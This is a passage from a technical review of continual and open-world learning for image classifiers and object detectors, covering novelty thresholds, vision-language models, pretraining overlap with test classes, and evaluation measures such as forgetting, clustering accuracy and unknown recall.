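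$$\ell_0 - \ell_k > \ln N_k - \ln \alpha$$

With 12,000 pictures in an expert, $\ln N_k$ is 9.4, so the untrained network has to fit the picture better by about 409. It can do so because a density model trained on zeros and ones probably rebuilds a 2 confidently and wrongly, while an untrained one produces a vague grey image that is less wrong. So α is mainly a novelty threshold on the scale of these density models, and a value that suits one kind of picture or network may not suit another.

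If α is set so low that the system creates too few experts, accuracy collapses, whereas almost three times too many experts mostly waste memory. A designer who doesn't know the number of tasks could therefore choose a high value. That might work less well on photographs, where the density models already struggle to choose among five experts. Lee and colleagues also propose removing surplus experts by comparing how well each pair explains the same data and deleting one of any pair that is too similar. In one run, this reduced the number of experts from seven to five and lowered accuracy from 87.1 to 86.0 per cent. An expert created by mistake is therefore easier to remove than a false class spread through the weights of a single network.

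They defend the tuning with an example. Suppose a designer is building a system to read handwritten letters and has only a to m. A value of α that separates those letters well should also work for n to z, because the new letters differ from each other about as much as the old ones do. PACO later relied on the same assumption when it rehearsed discovery on known classes. The assumption is reasonable for letters but, as with PACO, not for a camera tuned on four very different species.

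The second aid is the labels. Every training picture comes with a label, which affects the choice of expert through $p_k(y \mid x)$. Lee and colleagues found that this term had almost no effect compared with the density, so on three of the four streams they used a temperature of 0.01, which multiplies the differences between class scores by 100. The label "aardvark" then counts heavily against any expert that has never learned it, which helps to reveal the new task.

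CN-DPM does not need sharp boundaries between tasks. In a version of the MNIST stream where each new task gradually replaced the previous one, it scored 93.2 per cent, the same as with abrupt changes. With longer training, announcing the task boundaries raised accuracy only from 93.7 to 93.8 per cent.

A change in appearance is enough for the system to create a new expert, even without a new class. In the stream of digits and house numbers, both collections have the same ten classes, 0 to 9, yet the intended result was a second expert. If a camera switched to infrared, the system might therefore create a new expert for zebras it had already learned to recognize.

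### How later systems changed the design

*LargeMonitor* criticises CN-DPM and similar systems on this point, because a low likelihood shows that the data have changed but not why. It separates detection from learning. A frozen vision model, DINOv3, computes features for each batch, and the system measures how similar their pattern of variation is to that of recent pictures in a buffer. This similarity $C_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The system then accumulates evidence of a drop:

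$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + (m - C_t) - \kappa\sigma\bigr)$$

Here $m$ is the recent median similarity, $\sigma$ measures its usual fluctuation, and $\kappa$ sets how much fluctuation to ignore. With $m = 0.90$, $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a batch with a similarity of 0.84 adds 0.05 to $S_t$, while an ordinary batch subtracts 0.01. If the alarm limit is 0.10, one odd batch doesn't trigger an alarm, but three in a row do.

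After an alarm, a model that handles both pictures and text examines the most unusual pictures and decides whether the cause is a new class, a new domain, corrupted data or a false alarm. The learner might then add a module for a new species, adjust to infrared pictures, or skip a batch taken with a dirty lens. This diagnosis addresses a weakness that SHELS and CN-DPM share. But the training pictures still have labels. The alarm also depends on whole batches, so it could miss a species that makes up 1 per cent of the pictures.

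Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, do without batches. Their system, PLDA, examines one input at a time and asks a person to name each one that it flags. It uses the frozen features of DINOv2, one mean per class and a single covariance matrix for all classes, which it estimates once from the initial classes. A new name starts a new class, and each further example moves the mean:

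$$\mu_i \leftarrow \frac{n_i\,\mu_i + \phi(x)}{n_i + 1}$$

PLDA treats a class as "emerging" until its mean has received a set number of updates. An input closest to an emerging class counts as novel even if it lies very near the mean. The second and third porcupines therefore also go to the warden, who supplies the examples the class needs. If she says that a flagged picture shows one of the original classes, the system changes nothing, so a foggy zebra takes a moment of her time but cannot create a false species. If the system accepts an aardvark as a buffalo, she doesn't see the picture.

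Like the design that lost to SHELS in the alternating runs, this system uses Mahalanobis distances, fixed features and one summary per class. Yet Kaymak and colleagues report accuracy very close to that of joint training. The difference is probably due to the pretrained model, whose features already separate most things the system will meet, so the system no longer has to learn new features. Kaymak and colleagues criticise SHELS for evaluating detection and learning separately, but they overlook the alternating runs, which tested the two together. They also criticise it for learning offline, which is fair, because SHELS trained repeatedly on a ready-made collection of each new class.

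PLDA still uses a novelty threshold and relies on people to draw the boundaries between new classes. In the base-rate example, all 585 flags would become questions for the warden. Rios and colleagues' COUQ requires far fewer questions, but it works on stored batches.

Other systems try to work without labels during the stream. *DP-BOA* (2026) uses a Dirichlet process rule like CN-DPM's to assign each unlabelled picture to an existing category or a new one. It trains its network on labelled known classes and then freezes it, so the features don't improve as new categories appear. A rule of this type still needs a constant such as α.

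*UniMem* (2026) also stores unfamiliar samples in a short-term memory, up to 1,600 of them, but doesn't treat them as a single group. When the memory is full, UniMem measures how alike the samples are by how well they compress together, then groups them with a clustering method that can leave isolated samples out. Groups of high enough quality become new modules, and all other samples stay in the memory. At a waterhole, aardvarks and porcupines might form separate groups, while the sample from a leopard's only visit could stay in the memory in case the leopard returned. Here too, somebody has to choose the limits on group quality.

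The method in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* needs neither pure batches nor labels for new classes, but its data still come in separate stages.

Parmar and Thakur's OpenCML detects new categories of short texts, groups and names them, and learns them without a person's help. It rejects a text if no known class scores at least 0.5, and it trains on the new groups together with stored examples of older classes. Accuracy fell quickly over the four rounds. On banking requests, it fell from 89.6 per cent with 14 classes to 54.7 per cent with 20, even with the largest store of 1,500 examples. On programming questions, it fell from 90.0 per cent with three classes to 71.3 per cent with nine.

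## What large pretrained vocabularies change

Several of the later systems start from a model pretrained on a large share of the pictures on the internet. Its training data almost certainly included photographs of aardvarks, porcupines and leopards, many with captions naming them, so it isn't clear in what sense these animals can still be new to the model.

Whether a category is new depends on which classes count as known. For a pretrained model, the known classes could be the names a user has typed in, the names the model can match to the right pictures, or everything in its training data. A category can be missing from any of these.

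| The category is | Example at the waterhole | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted: nobody has supplied its name | An aardvark, when the list contains only zebra, buffalo, elephant and lion | The name |
| Poorly grounded: the model has met the name but does not link it reliably to the right pictures | A rare antelope that captions seldom identify | Pictures with the name attached |
| Absent: the training data do not contain the thing | A species that nobody has photographed yet | Pictures, a name and perhaps better features |

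### Matching pictures to names

A vision-language model such as CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and both produce points in the same feature space. Training on captioned pictures moves each picture towards its own caption and away from other captions. To classify a picture $x$, the software encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra" for every class $k$ and picks the class whose text features $t_k$ are most similar to the picture's features $e(x)$:

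$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \cos\bigl(e(x), t_k\bigr)$$

The text features act as prototypes, so a user can add a class just by typing its name. A model that can match any name it receives is called open-vocabulary. In an open world, nobody supplies the name. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. An open-vocabulary detector suits a user who asks it to "find the bottle", whereas an open-world detector never receives the names of the unknown classes. *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) instead uses "open world detection" as an umbrella term that includes open-vocabulary methods.

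Suppose an image of an aardvark has similarities of 0.18, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.17 to the names "zebra", "buffalo", "elephant" and "lion". CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before the softmax, so "buffalo" gets a probability of about 70 per cent. If someone adds "aardvark" to the list and its similarity is 0.31, it gets more than 99.9 per cent, because the model could already identify the animal and lacked only the name.

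Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, measured how well vision-language models detect that the correct name is missing from their list. They ran six models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the correct name removed, so that every answer in the second run was wrong. They checked whether the models' confidence separated the correct answers from these forced errors. For the best model, a confidence threshold that kept 95 per cent of the correct answers also let through about 53 per cent of the forced errors, according to the published counts. The test is hard because the most similar classes usually stay on the list when the correct name is removed. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, for example.

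Listing every noun in the dictionary would probably not avoid the problem. When Miller and colleagues added names from WordNet that were related to ImageNet's classes, though not too closely, both classification and rejection got worse as the list grew. They also tried adding meaningless strings such as "braxl" to attract pictures that match no real name. With 2,500 of these, the model ImageBind made 22,872 forced errors instead of 50,000, but its accuracy when the correct name was on the list fell from 76.8 to 68.4 per cent.

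### How firmly a name is tied to pictures

Poor grounding is a matter of degree. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) counts how often ImageNet's class names occur in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of web pictures, and finds that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the count, so going from 100 mentions to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Some frequently mentioned classes still had low accuracy.

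Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, nevertheless try to separate the concepts each model recognises from those it doesn't. Their benchmark pairs pictures with 560 phrases. To set a model's threshold, they measure how similar it rates 2,000 unrelated pictures, such as handwritten digits and pets, to the phrases, and choose a value that only about 5 per cent of these pictures exceed for any phrase. They count a model as recognising a concept if a picture's similarity to its assigned phrase is above that threshold.

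None of the 37 models recognised the concept in more than 80 per cent of the 30,752 pictures, or in more than 60 per cent of a harder subset. Average recognition on the harder subset did not improve every year. It was 23 per cent for models released in 2021, 48 for 2022, 41 for 2023, 51 for 2024 and 52 for 2025. A model can also fail on a concept it knows, because some pictures show things from odd viewpoints or contain misleading text. The harder subset consists of pictures that one CLIP model matched poorly with their phrases, so it would include any picture that a web search had returned for the wrong phrase.

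### Answers without a list

Multimodal language models accept pictures and answer in free text, so they don't need a list of category names. But software that counts animals has to turn each answer into a category. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared ways of doing this on 31,250 ImageNet pictures from 625 classes, after correcting the pictures' labels.

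In the open-ended version, the model can answer with any name. A text encoder converts the answer into features, and the software assigns the class name with the nearest features. In the fixed-list version, the prompt lists all 1,000 class names, and any other answer counts as wrong. A third version also lists the names in the prompt but maps any other answer to the nearest class name.

| Model | Open-ended | Fixed list | Fixed list with mapping | Off-list answers, all pictures | Off-list answers, pictures with no valid label |
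|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% | 5.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.6% | 52.8% | 62.8% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 68.2% | 72.4% | 72.6% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Two of the four models did better without the list. Earlier studies had found open-ended answers consistently worse, a result Kisel and colleagues attribute to crude text matching. The best conventional classifier, trained on ImageNet's labels, still reached 90.0 per cent. The open-ended prompt also hinted at the categories, because it included a few example answers to show how specific the names should be.

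The last column covers the 4 per cent of pictures that show nothing on the list. Every model gave off-list names more often for these pictures. In an open world, such an answer may be the right name for something nobody listed, although Kisel and colleagues call these answers hallucinations. For example, GPT-4o answered "seagull" for one picture, and ImageNet has no seagull class. Mapping the answer to the nearest listed name would discard this information. At the waterhole, it would change a correct answer of "aardvark" to one of the four original species.

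Off-list answers are a weak sign of novelty, though. GPT-4o gave a listed name for 84 per cent of the pictures with no valid label, and an off-list name for about 5 per cent of the others. The prompt told the models to stay on the list, so a prompt that allowed "none of these" might work better. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would probably also do better, but Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 because of problems with its API.

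Some object detectors that work without a prompt still rely on a built-in list of tags. Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026) point out in *Identifying the Unknown* that one of them, YOLOE, matches objects against 4,585 tags, many of which do not name objects. Their own system, AnomNOVIC, learns what a robot's empty table looks like, redraws each new picture without objects, and treats the places where the original and the redrawn picture differ as objects. A second network then writes a name for each, from a vocabulary of about 43,000 nouns.

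AnomNOVIC reached an average precision of 47.1 out of 100 on a test with 17 kinds of object. This score combines finding objects with naming them. Giving the method a list of possible names raised the score to 59.0. It is better suited to tabletops than to outdoor scenes such as a waterhole, where the grass and light change.

### A wildcard for unlisted objects

*YOLO-UniOW* (Liu, Feng et al., 2024) adds a category for unlisted objects to an open-vocabulary object detector. It first tunes the text features of the word "object" on the pretraining data, counting every labelled object as an "object". It then uses these features to train a second set, the "unknown" wildcard. A region becomes a training example for the wildcard if it scores above 0.01 for "object" and overlaps little with any labelled known object.

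Once people have named and labelled a new class, its name joins the vocabulary. The system tunes the text features of that name and then freezes them, without changing the rest of the network. In a test that added 80 everyday classes in four groups of 20, average precision on the first group was 70.4 both before and after the second group was added, but it was only 42.9 on the second.

In the same test, the small version of YOLO-UniOW found 49 per cent of the unlisted objects when given only the word "object", and 81 per cent with the trained wildcard. However, its pretraining data included Objects365, which has labelled boxes for 365 kinds of everyday object, among them nearly all of the 80 test classes. The wildcard had therefore learned from labelled examples of the objects it later had to find as unknowns. On driving scenes from another collection, it found only 30 to 38 per cent.

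NEST is a useful comparison because it uses neither prompts nor text features. It found 30 to 44 per cent of unknown objects on similar tests with everyday classes. The two designs differ in other ways, so pretraining may explain only part of the gap. The NEST team found that their starting system had correctly located and labelled 61 per cent of the unknown objects in one test, then dropped them from its final selection because pieces of background scored higher. NEST instead ranks regions by how well they fit any object. It also places unknown objects in broader groups, such as "animal" for a zebra, if someone supplies the hierarchy.

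### Teaching an object detector new names

A wildcard can find an object that the model cannot name, but it does not fix poor grounding. To address this, *COVD* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a setting called continual open-vocabulary object detection. The detector learns successive groups of new concepts without access to earlier images, and must keep both the concepts it has learned and its original vocabulary.

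The NoIn-Det paper argues that pretrained networks can often represent a new thing without being able to name it. For example, the features of the quokka, a small marsupial listed under its Latin name, *Setonix brachyurus*, sensibly fall between those of kangaroos and mice, but the name is not linked to them. NoIn-Det therefore freezes the image network and trains only the last layers of the text network. To limit forgetting, it keeps the text features of earlier names close to their previous values and blocks changes to the half of the trainable weights that affect those names most.

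The benchmark has 114 concepts in seven groups, which arrive in the order shown. The last row shows COCO, a standard set of 80 everyday classes that the original detector detected well. All figures are average precision.

| Concepts | Before training | Right after learning the group | After all seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 animals | 5.9 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| 6 kinds of clothing | 10.7 | 47.1 | 18.2 |
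| 4 bladed and similar weapons | 27.1 | 71.0 | 31.1 |
| 28 foods | 9.5 | 72.8 | 43.2 |
| 8 instruments | 31.3 | 62.5 | 35.7 |
| 25 plants | 3.5 | 69.6 | 63.7 |
| 18 vessels | 4.1 | 70.4 | 70.4 |
| COCO's everyday classes | 54.4 | – | 41.7 |

The seven groups averaged 13 before training and 69 right after. Since the picture network never changed, its features must already have separated most of these things, which supports the argument about names. But forgetting was still severe. By the end, the weapons and instruments scored only about four points higher than at the start, and the original vocabulary had lost almost 13 points. A rival method, KeepLoRA, kept slightly more of the original vocabulary (43.8) but learned almost nothing new.

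YOLO-UniOW avoids this loss by storing separate text features for each class, whereas NoIn-Det's names share one network. Zhang and colleagues object that storing new knowledge outside the network does not truly teach the model, and that the stored material has to be managed as it grows. For a camera that only has to recognise animals, storing one small vector per species seems a minor burden.

People supply all the class boundaries in this setting. The concepts arrive in separate groups, with names, labelled boxes and about 39 training pictures each. They may have appeared in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues chose concepts that CLIP and their starting detector handled poorly, so the test mainly concerns weak grounding.

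### Whether "novel" test classes are novel

In many standard tests, the network's pretraining data already included pictures of the "novel" classes, as DINOv3-L's almost certainly did for CIFAR-10. *Large-scale Pre-trained Models are Surprisingly Strong in Incremental Novel Class Discovery* (2023) acknowledges this possibility for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, because its network, DINO, was pretrained on ImageNet. It reports that ImageNet shares only two classes with the CUB bird dataset and none with the Herbarium 19 plant dataset. Pretraining data drawn from across the web probably includes most of the bird classes as well.

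Pretraining data can share classes with a test set without containing its pictures. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) searched the 14.2 million pictures of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, for copies of test pictures. It found none from CIFAR-10 or CUB, and 25 of the 3,669 from a pet dataset. Web collections can contain more. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that a model pretrained on LAION was about 14 points more accurate on ImageNet pictures that had leaked into LAION than on those that had not. Some of that gap may be because widely copied pictures are clearer and easier to classify.

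Overlap may also help novelty detection. *In or Out?* (2023) split the novel classes of its NINCO test by whether they appear in ImageNet-21K, and most models and detectors did better on the classes that do. The paper reports this result with caution because the two groups contain 9 and 55 classes and differ in difficulty.

Results without pretraining are much worse. *Composing Novel Classes* (2024) trained a small network from scratch for category discovery. On CUB, its method categorised 17 per cent of all pictures correctly, and 15 per cent of those from novel classes. PACO, which had to categorise each picture immediately, reached 50 per cent with DINO features. The comparison is rough, since the networks and tests differ. But CUB shares only two classes with ImageNet, so most of the benefit of pretraining there probably comes from general features for feathers, beaks and colours rather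 than from training on the same species.

Two other results suggest that overlap matters little. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) removed the ImageNet classes that matched its unseen ones, such as three kinds of chair for "desk chair", and found only marginal changes in accuracy. It adds that even these changes might have come from having less training data. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) compared 12 datasets and found no noticeable difference between those with and without possible overlap.

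The latter also argues that testing a model on pictures from its pretraining data may be fairly realistic, given how much of the internet such models train on. I find this convincing for the waterhole, because photographs of aardvarks are plentiful online and the reserve has no reason to prefer a model that has never trained on one. The argument is weaker for a factory's private record of faults, a newly designed product or an animal that nobody has photographed. For these, a high score on familiar classes is weak evidence of how well the system would perform.

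Researchers can exclude overlapping classes if the pretraining collection is public. Kim and colleagues did so for MORE. Rios and colleagues chose most of CONCLAD's test data to avoid ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but kept CIFAR-100 because it is widely used. *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) separates seen from unseen concepts when training the layer that connects an image network to a language model, which controls what that layer learns but not what the image network learned earlier. CLIP's training data are not public, so nobody can fully check them for overlap. A test could instead use things that first appeared after a model's training data ended.

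## How boundary-free learning is tested

A model pretrained on pictures of the "novel" classes starts a test with information that the experimenters did not intend to give it. Experimenters also often give information deliberately. They may announce when new classes begin, state how many there are, deliver them in separate batches or label their pictures. Someone may also have set a threshold using examples of the new classes. The table compares the main kinds of test on these points.

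| Test | When a new class begins | How many new classes | Pure batches | Who labels new classes | Thresholds set with novel data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental learning | Announced | Given for each block | Yes, each block holds only new classes | People label every picture | Usually no threshold |
| Task-free learning with blurred boundaries | Not announced, but the first label reveals it | The labels reveal it | No | People label every picture | Usually no threshold |
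| Continual category discovery | The start of each stage is known | Often given, sometimes estimated | Usually mixed with older classes | Nobody | Depends on the method |
| On-the-fly category discovery | Not announced | Not given | No, pictures arrive one at a time | Nobody | Some methods tune for each dataset, PACO uses known classes only |
| Open-world object detection | Announced | Given, 20 per task | Only the new classes carry labels, but pictures also show other objects | The dataset's own labels stand in for a person | Yes in the first system, mostly not in later ones |

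Tests of continual category discovery can differ even though they share a name. In the earliest form that He and colleagues describe, each stage contains only novel classes, so the system can assume every picture belongs to a new class. Later versions mix in pictures of older classes. SHELS's alternating runs hid the start of each new class, but their pure batches offset much of the added difficulty.

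### Streams with blurred boundaries

Researchers have removed the sharp boundaries between tasks in stages. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) split CIFAR-10 into blocks and then replaced 10 per cent of each block with images from the others. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) let each new task gradually replace the previous one. Some existing methods could not run on this stream because they need to know when a task ends. But each batch contained about two classes on average, so the classes were still mostly separated.

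Si-Blurry is a widely used version today. The experimenter sets what share of the classes appears in only one session, and how widely the pictures of the other classes are spread across sessions. *FlyPrompt* (2026) explains that classes can therefore return, and that the number of active classes and the number of pictures per class vary at random. The learner isn't given the session number, which would provide almost no information about the data when almost no class is limited to one session.

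Every picture in Si-Blurry still has a label, according to the definition in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026). The paper tests a popular type of method that keeps a pool of prompts and picks one for each picture by similarity, with the aim that different prompts will serve different classes. On CIFAR-100, final accuracy was 82.1 per cent when prompts were picked by similarity, 81.9 when they were picked at random and 82.4 when one prompt was used for everything. These differences are well within the variation between runs, so picking by similarity, which was meant to work out which task a picture came from, had no measurable benefit.

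A stream can also switch abruptly between tasks without marking the switches. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) trains a language model on sequences of up to 15 text tasks, in several different orders, and withholds the task names and switching points. For a method that looks for sudden changes, these switches are much easier to detect than a new category that slowly becomes more common.

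Announcing task switches seems to matter little when all the data have labels. *FlyPrompt* found no measurable benefit from it on Si-Blurry, and the earlier CN-DPM gained only 0.1 points from it on digits. A good score on a blurred stream therefore shows that a system can resist forgetting under realistic mixing, but it is not evidence that the system could have discovered the classes itself.

### Average accuracy and forgetting

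Let $a_{t,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the system has learned task $t$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. The two standard measures are

$$\text{final average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}, \qquad \text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Bigl(\max_{t<T} a_{t,j} - a_{T,j}\Bigr)$$

Suppose the camera learns its species in three blocks.

| Species | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 |
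|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, buffalo, elephant, lion | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| Aardvark, porcupine | – | 90% | 75% |
| Leopard, hyena | – | – | 90% |

The final average accuracy is (60 + 75 + 90)/3 = 75 per cent. Accuracy has fallen 35 points from its best value on the first block and 15 on the second, so average forgetting is 25 points. Forgetting should be reported with accuracy, because a system that never learned to recognise porcupines would show no forgetting of them.

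Methods with similar average accuracy can also perform very differently on a single block of classes. In the 2019 test on CIFAR-10, a method that stored randomly chosen pictures averaged 29.0 per cent, and one that chose pictures by their effect on training averaged 29.6 per cent. On the first block of classes, the random method ended at 0 per cent and the other at 9.4 per cent.

In continual category discovery, He and colleagues describe a forgetting measure that uses the largest drop in accuracy at any stage instead of the final drop. If accuracy on the originally labelled classes starts at 80 per cent and then goes to 74, 68 and 71 per cent, the measure is 12 points, although the final drop is 9. They pair this measure with the final accuracy on novel classes.

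All these measures depend on how the experimenter divides the stream into parts. For example, a model's accuracy on zebras over four weeks might be 95, 70, 88 and 80 per cent. If the experimenter measures every week, forgetting is 95 − 80 = 15 points. If the experimenter measures only after weeks two and four, it is 70 − 80 = −10 points, and the model appears to have improved.

Dividing the same stream differently can also change the model. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to copy a second network whose weights moved along a smooth path, so the stream had no natural tasks. When they cut the path into more tasks while keeping the total computation constant, the learner ended up worse on the parts of the path least similar to the last task and better on the most similar parts. Reversing the order of the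 tasks reversed which parts it lost, and shuffling them removed any link between a part's position and how well the learner retained it. These experiments are small and controlled, and Korte and colleagues leave standard benchmarks to future work.

The choice of classes in each task also affects scores on an ordinary benchmark. *Rethinking Momentum Knowledge Distillation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) reports that one replay method reached 61.0 per cent on the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, but 72.1 per cent when that task was easy and 51.6 per cent when it was hard. Comparisons between papers are therefore only meaningful if the papers split and order the classes in the same way.

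### Matching groups to classes

A system that forms its own groups gives them no names, so the scorer has to decide which group stands for which class. Clustering accuracy uses the assignment that gives the best score. Suppose there are $M$ pictures, and picture $i$ has true class $y_i$ and lies in group $g_i$. Then

$$\text{ACC} = \max_{p} \frac{\text{number of pictures with } p(g_i) = y_i}{M}$$

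Here $p$ is a one-to-one assignment of groups to classes, and the maximum is over all such assignments. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. If the system splits one species into three groups, only one of them can count as that species.

Suppose a month's pictures include 100 buffalo, a known class, and 100 aardvarks, a novel one. The system has an output it learned as "buffalo" and one new group.

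| | "Buffalo" output | New group |
|---|---|---|
| Buffalo | 60 | 40 |
| Aardvarks | 80 | 20 |

The same result can earn three different scores:

- **Fixed names.** If the known output must keep its name, 60 buffalo and 20 aardvarks are in the right place, and accuracy is 40 per cent.
- **One matching for everything.** The best assignment swaps the names, so that the "buffalo" output stands for aardvarks. Now 80 aardvarks and 40 buffalo count as correct, which gives 60 per cent.
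- **Separate matchings for known and novel classes.** The known classes choose their best group, and the novel classes then choose theirs independently. Both choose the "buffalo" output, so 60 buffalo and 80 aardvarks count as correct, which gives 70 per cent.

The last score rewards a system for putting two species in one group. Separate matching made sense in novel category discovery, where every unlabelled picture belonged to a new class. He and colleagues report that a single matching is now the most common choice when the unlabelled pictures also include known classes. The choice of matching can affect the score as much as the choice of method. On CUB, the system in *Learning through Creation* scored 15 points lower with a single matching.

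For a deployed camera, fixed names are the fairest standard for known classes, because the warden will read "buffalo" as buffalo. New groups must first be matched to true classes, but the test should then keep that matching for the rest of the stream. If the scorer redoes the matching at every stage, a group can stand for porcupines one month and leopards the next without lowering the score.

### Delay and false alarms in a stream

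AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a detector separates two fixed sets of images, but they don't measure when its errors happen. A camera that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of its zebra images throughout the year could have the same false-positive rate as one that rejects nearly all of them during a few foggy weeks.

Tests on a stream of pictures also measure detection delay and false-alarm rate. Detection delay is the number of pictures between the arrival of a new class and the alarm. The false-alarm rate is how often the system raises an alarm when no new class has arrived. Shortening the delay usually raises the false-alarm rate, and vice versa.

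For example, suppose a detector flags 5 per cent of known pictures and 90 per cent of novel ones, each independently. If one flag is enough for an alarm, the alarm comes 1.1 pictures after a complete switch to a new species, on average, but a false alarm comes every 20 pictures. Requiring three flags in a row changes this greatly. The average number of pictures until a run of three flags is

$$\frac{1-p^3}{(1-p)\,p^3}$$

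where $p$ is the chance of a flag. This gives a delay of 3.7 pictures and a false alarm about once in 8,400 pictures.

The rule works only because all the pictures after the change show the new species. If the new species makes up 1 per cent of them, $p$ rises only from 0.05 to 0.0585, and an alarm comes about every 5,300 pictures instead of every 8,400. Nobody could tell from these alarms that a new species had arrived. An average detection delay also needs to be reported with the share of new classes the system never detects, because the average leaves those classes out.

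The most systematic attempt to test unannounced change was SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2019. Some teams designed changes to game-like environments such as Monopoly and CartPole, and other teams built agents without knowing what the changes would be. Each agent played a long series of games, and partway through, the rules, objects or physics changed permanently. Evaluators recorded whether the agent raised an alarm too early, how many games it played before noticing the change, and how well its performance recovered. In some trials they told the agent when the change had come, so that they could distinguish slow detection from poor adaptation. The trials measured delay and false alarms directly, both of which matter for the camera. But each series contained only one lasting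 change, equivalent to a pure batch, and the agent had to recover its performance rather than build a growing set of categories.

### Open-world object detection

Training an object detector for an open world raises a problem that ordinary classification does not. The training images show many unlabelled objects, and the standard procedure treats anything unlabelled as background. If the labels include cows but not giraffes, the detector learns to ignore any giraffes in the images.

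*Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a test. The detector must mark objects outside its known classes as "unknown", pass them to a person who names the ones of interest, and then learn those classes without retraining on all the data. The benchmark divides 80 everyday classes into four tasks of 20. In each task, only the current 20 classes are labeled, but objects from later tasks also appear in the pictures. During testing, objects from later tasks count as unknown.

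Joseph and colleagues' system, ORE, builds on Faster R-CNN, a detector whose first stage proposes regions that may contain an object of any kind.

1. ORE takes the highest-scoring regions that don't overlap a labelled object and labels them "unknown" for training.
2. It keeps a prototype for each known class and one for "unknown". Training pulls each object's features towards its own prototype and pushes them at least a set distance away from the others.
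3. It computes the energy score of each object and compares it with two curves, one fitted to known objects and one to unknown objects. An object counts as unknown if the second curve fits its energy better.
4. After each task, it trains again on a balanced store of old and new examples, with at least 50 per class.

The third step gives ORE information about novelty, because fitting the curves requires a validation set in which people have labelled the unknown objects. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) found that ORE also kept training on this set. When its weights were frozen during this step, average precision on known classes dropped from 58.5 to 54.0, and ORE mistook many known objects for unknown ones.

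### Measures for unknown objects

Average precision measures how well a detector finds and names known objects. A box drawn by the detector counts as right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The scorer ranks the detector's boxes for a class by confidence. In the simplest version, it then notes the precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) each time a box finds another real object, and averages these values. If there are two zebras and the ranked boxes are right, wrong and right, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and their average is 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over classes.

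Joseph and colleagues added two measures of confusion. Wilderness Impact compares precision without and with unknown objects in the test pictures:

$$\text{WI} = \frac{P_{\text{known}}}{P_{\text{known and unknown}}} - 1$$

If 80 of a detector's 100 boxes are right, its precision is 0.80. If it then draws 25 more wrong boxes around unknown animals, precision falls to 80/125 = 0.64, and WI is 0.25. The other measure counts the unknown objects that the detector labeled as a known class.

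On the first task, plain Faster R-CNN gave 13,396 unknown objects a known name, compared with 8,234 for ORE and 7,080 for a reference detector with labels for all objects. ORE also lowered WI from 0.070 to 0.022, while mAP on known classes stayed at about 56. On the second task, the mAP of Faster R-CNN without stored examples fell from 56 to 4 on the first 20 classes, whereas ORE's was still 52. Storing 400 examples per class instead of 50 made ORE slightly better on the old classes, but it then gave 11,461 unknown objects a known name instead of 7,772.

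A detector can do well on both confusion measures by ignoring unknown objects. Later papers therefore also report unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the detector marks as unknown. ORE's unknown recall was only 4.9, 2.9 and 3.9 per cent on the first three tasks. The measure doesn't apply to the fourth task, which has no unknown classes left.

Unknown recall does not penalise wrong "unknown" boxes, so a detector could raise its score by marking bushes and shadows as unknown. Precision would count these errors, but the datasets label only 80 kinds of object. A correct "unknown" box around a lamp post would also count as an error if lamp posts are not on the list.

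### Current results for object detectors

The benchmark has two versions. The original spreads related classes across different tasks. The second, which researchers usually consider harder, puts related classes in the same task, so all animals, for example, arrive together. These results are from the second version.

| Detector | Unknown recall, tasks 1, 2 and 3 | Known mAP after task 1 | Known mAP after task 4 |
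|---|---|---|---|
| ORE (2021) | 1.5%, 3.9%, 3.6% | 61.4 | 31.8 |
| BOUND (2025) | 22.6%, 24.8%, 28.3% | 72.7 | 44.4 |
| REAL-OW (2026) | 24.9%, 29.8%, 33.3% | 76.9 | 47.1 |
| O1O (2024) | 49.8%, 51.1%, 48.1% | 72.6 | 45.9 |
| DEUS (2026) | 68.7%, 62.9%, 60.7% | 71.6 | 48.8 |

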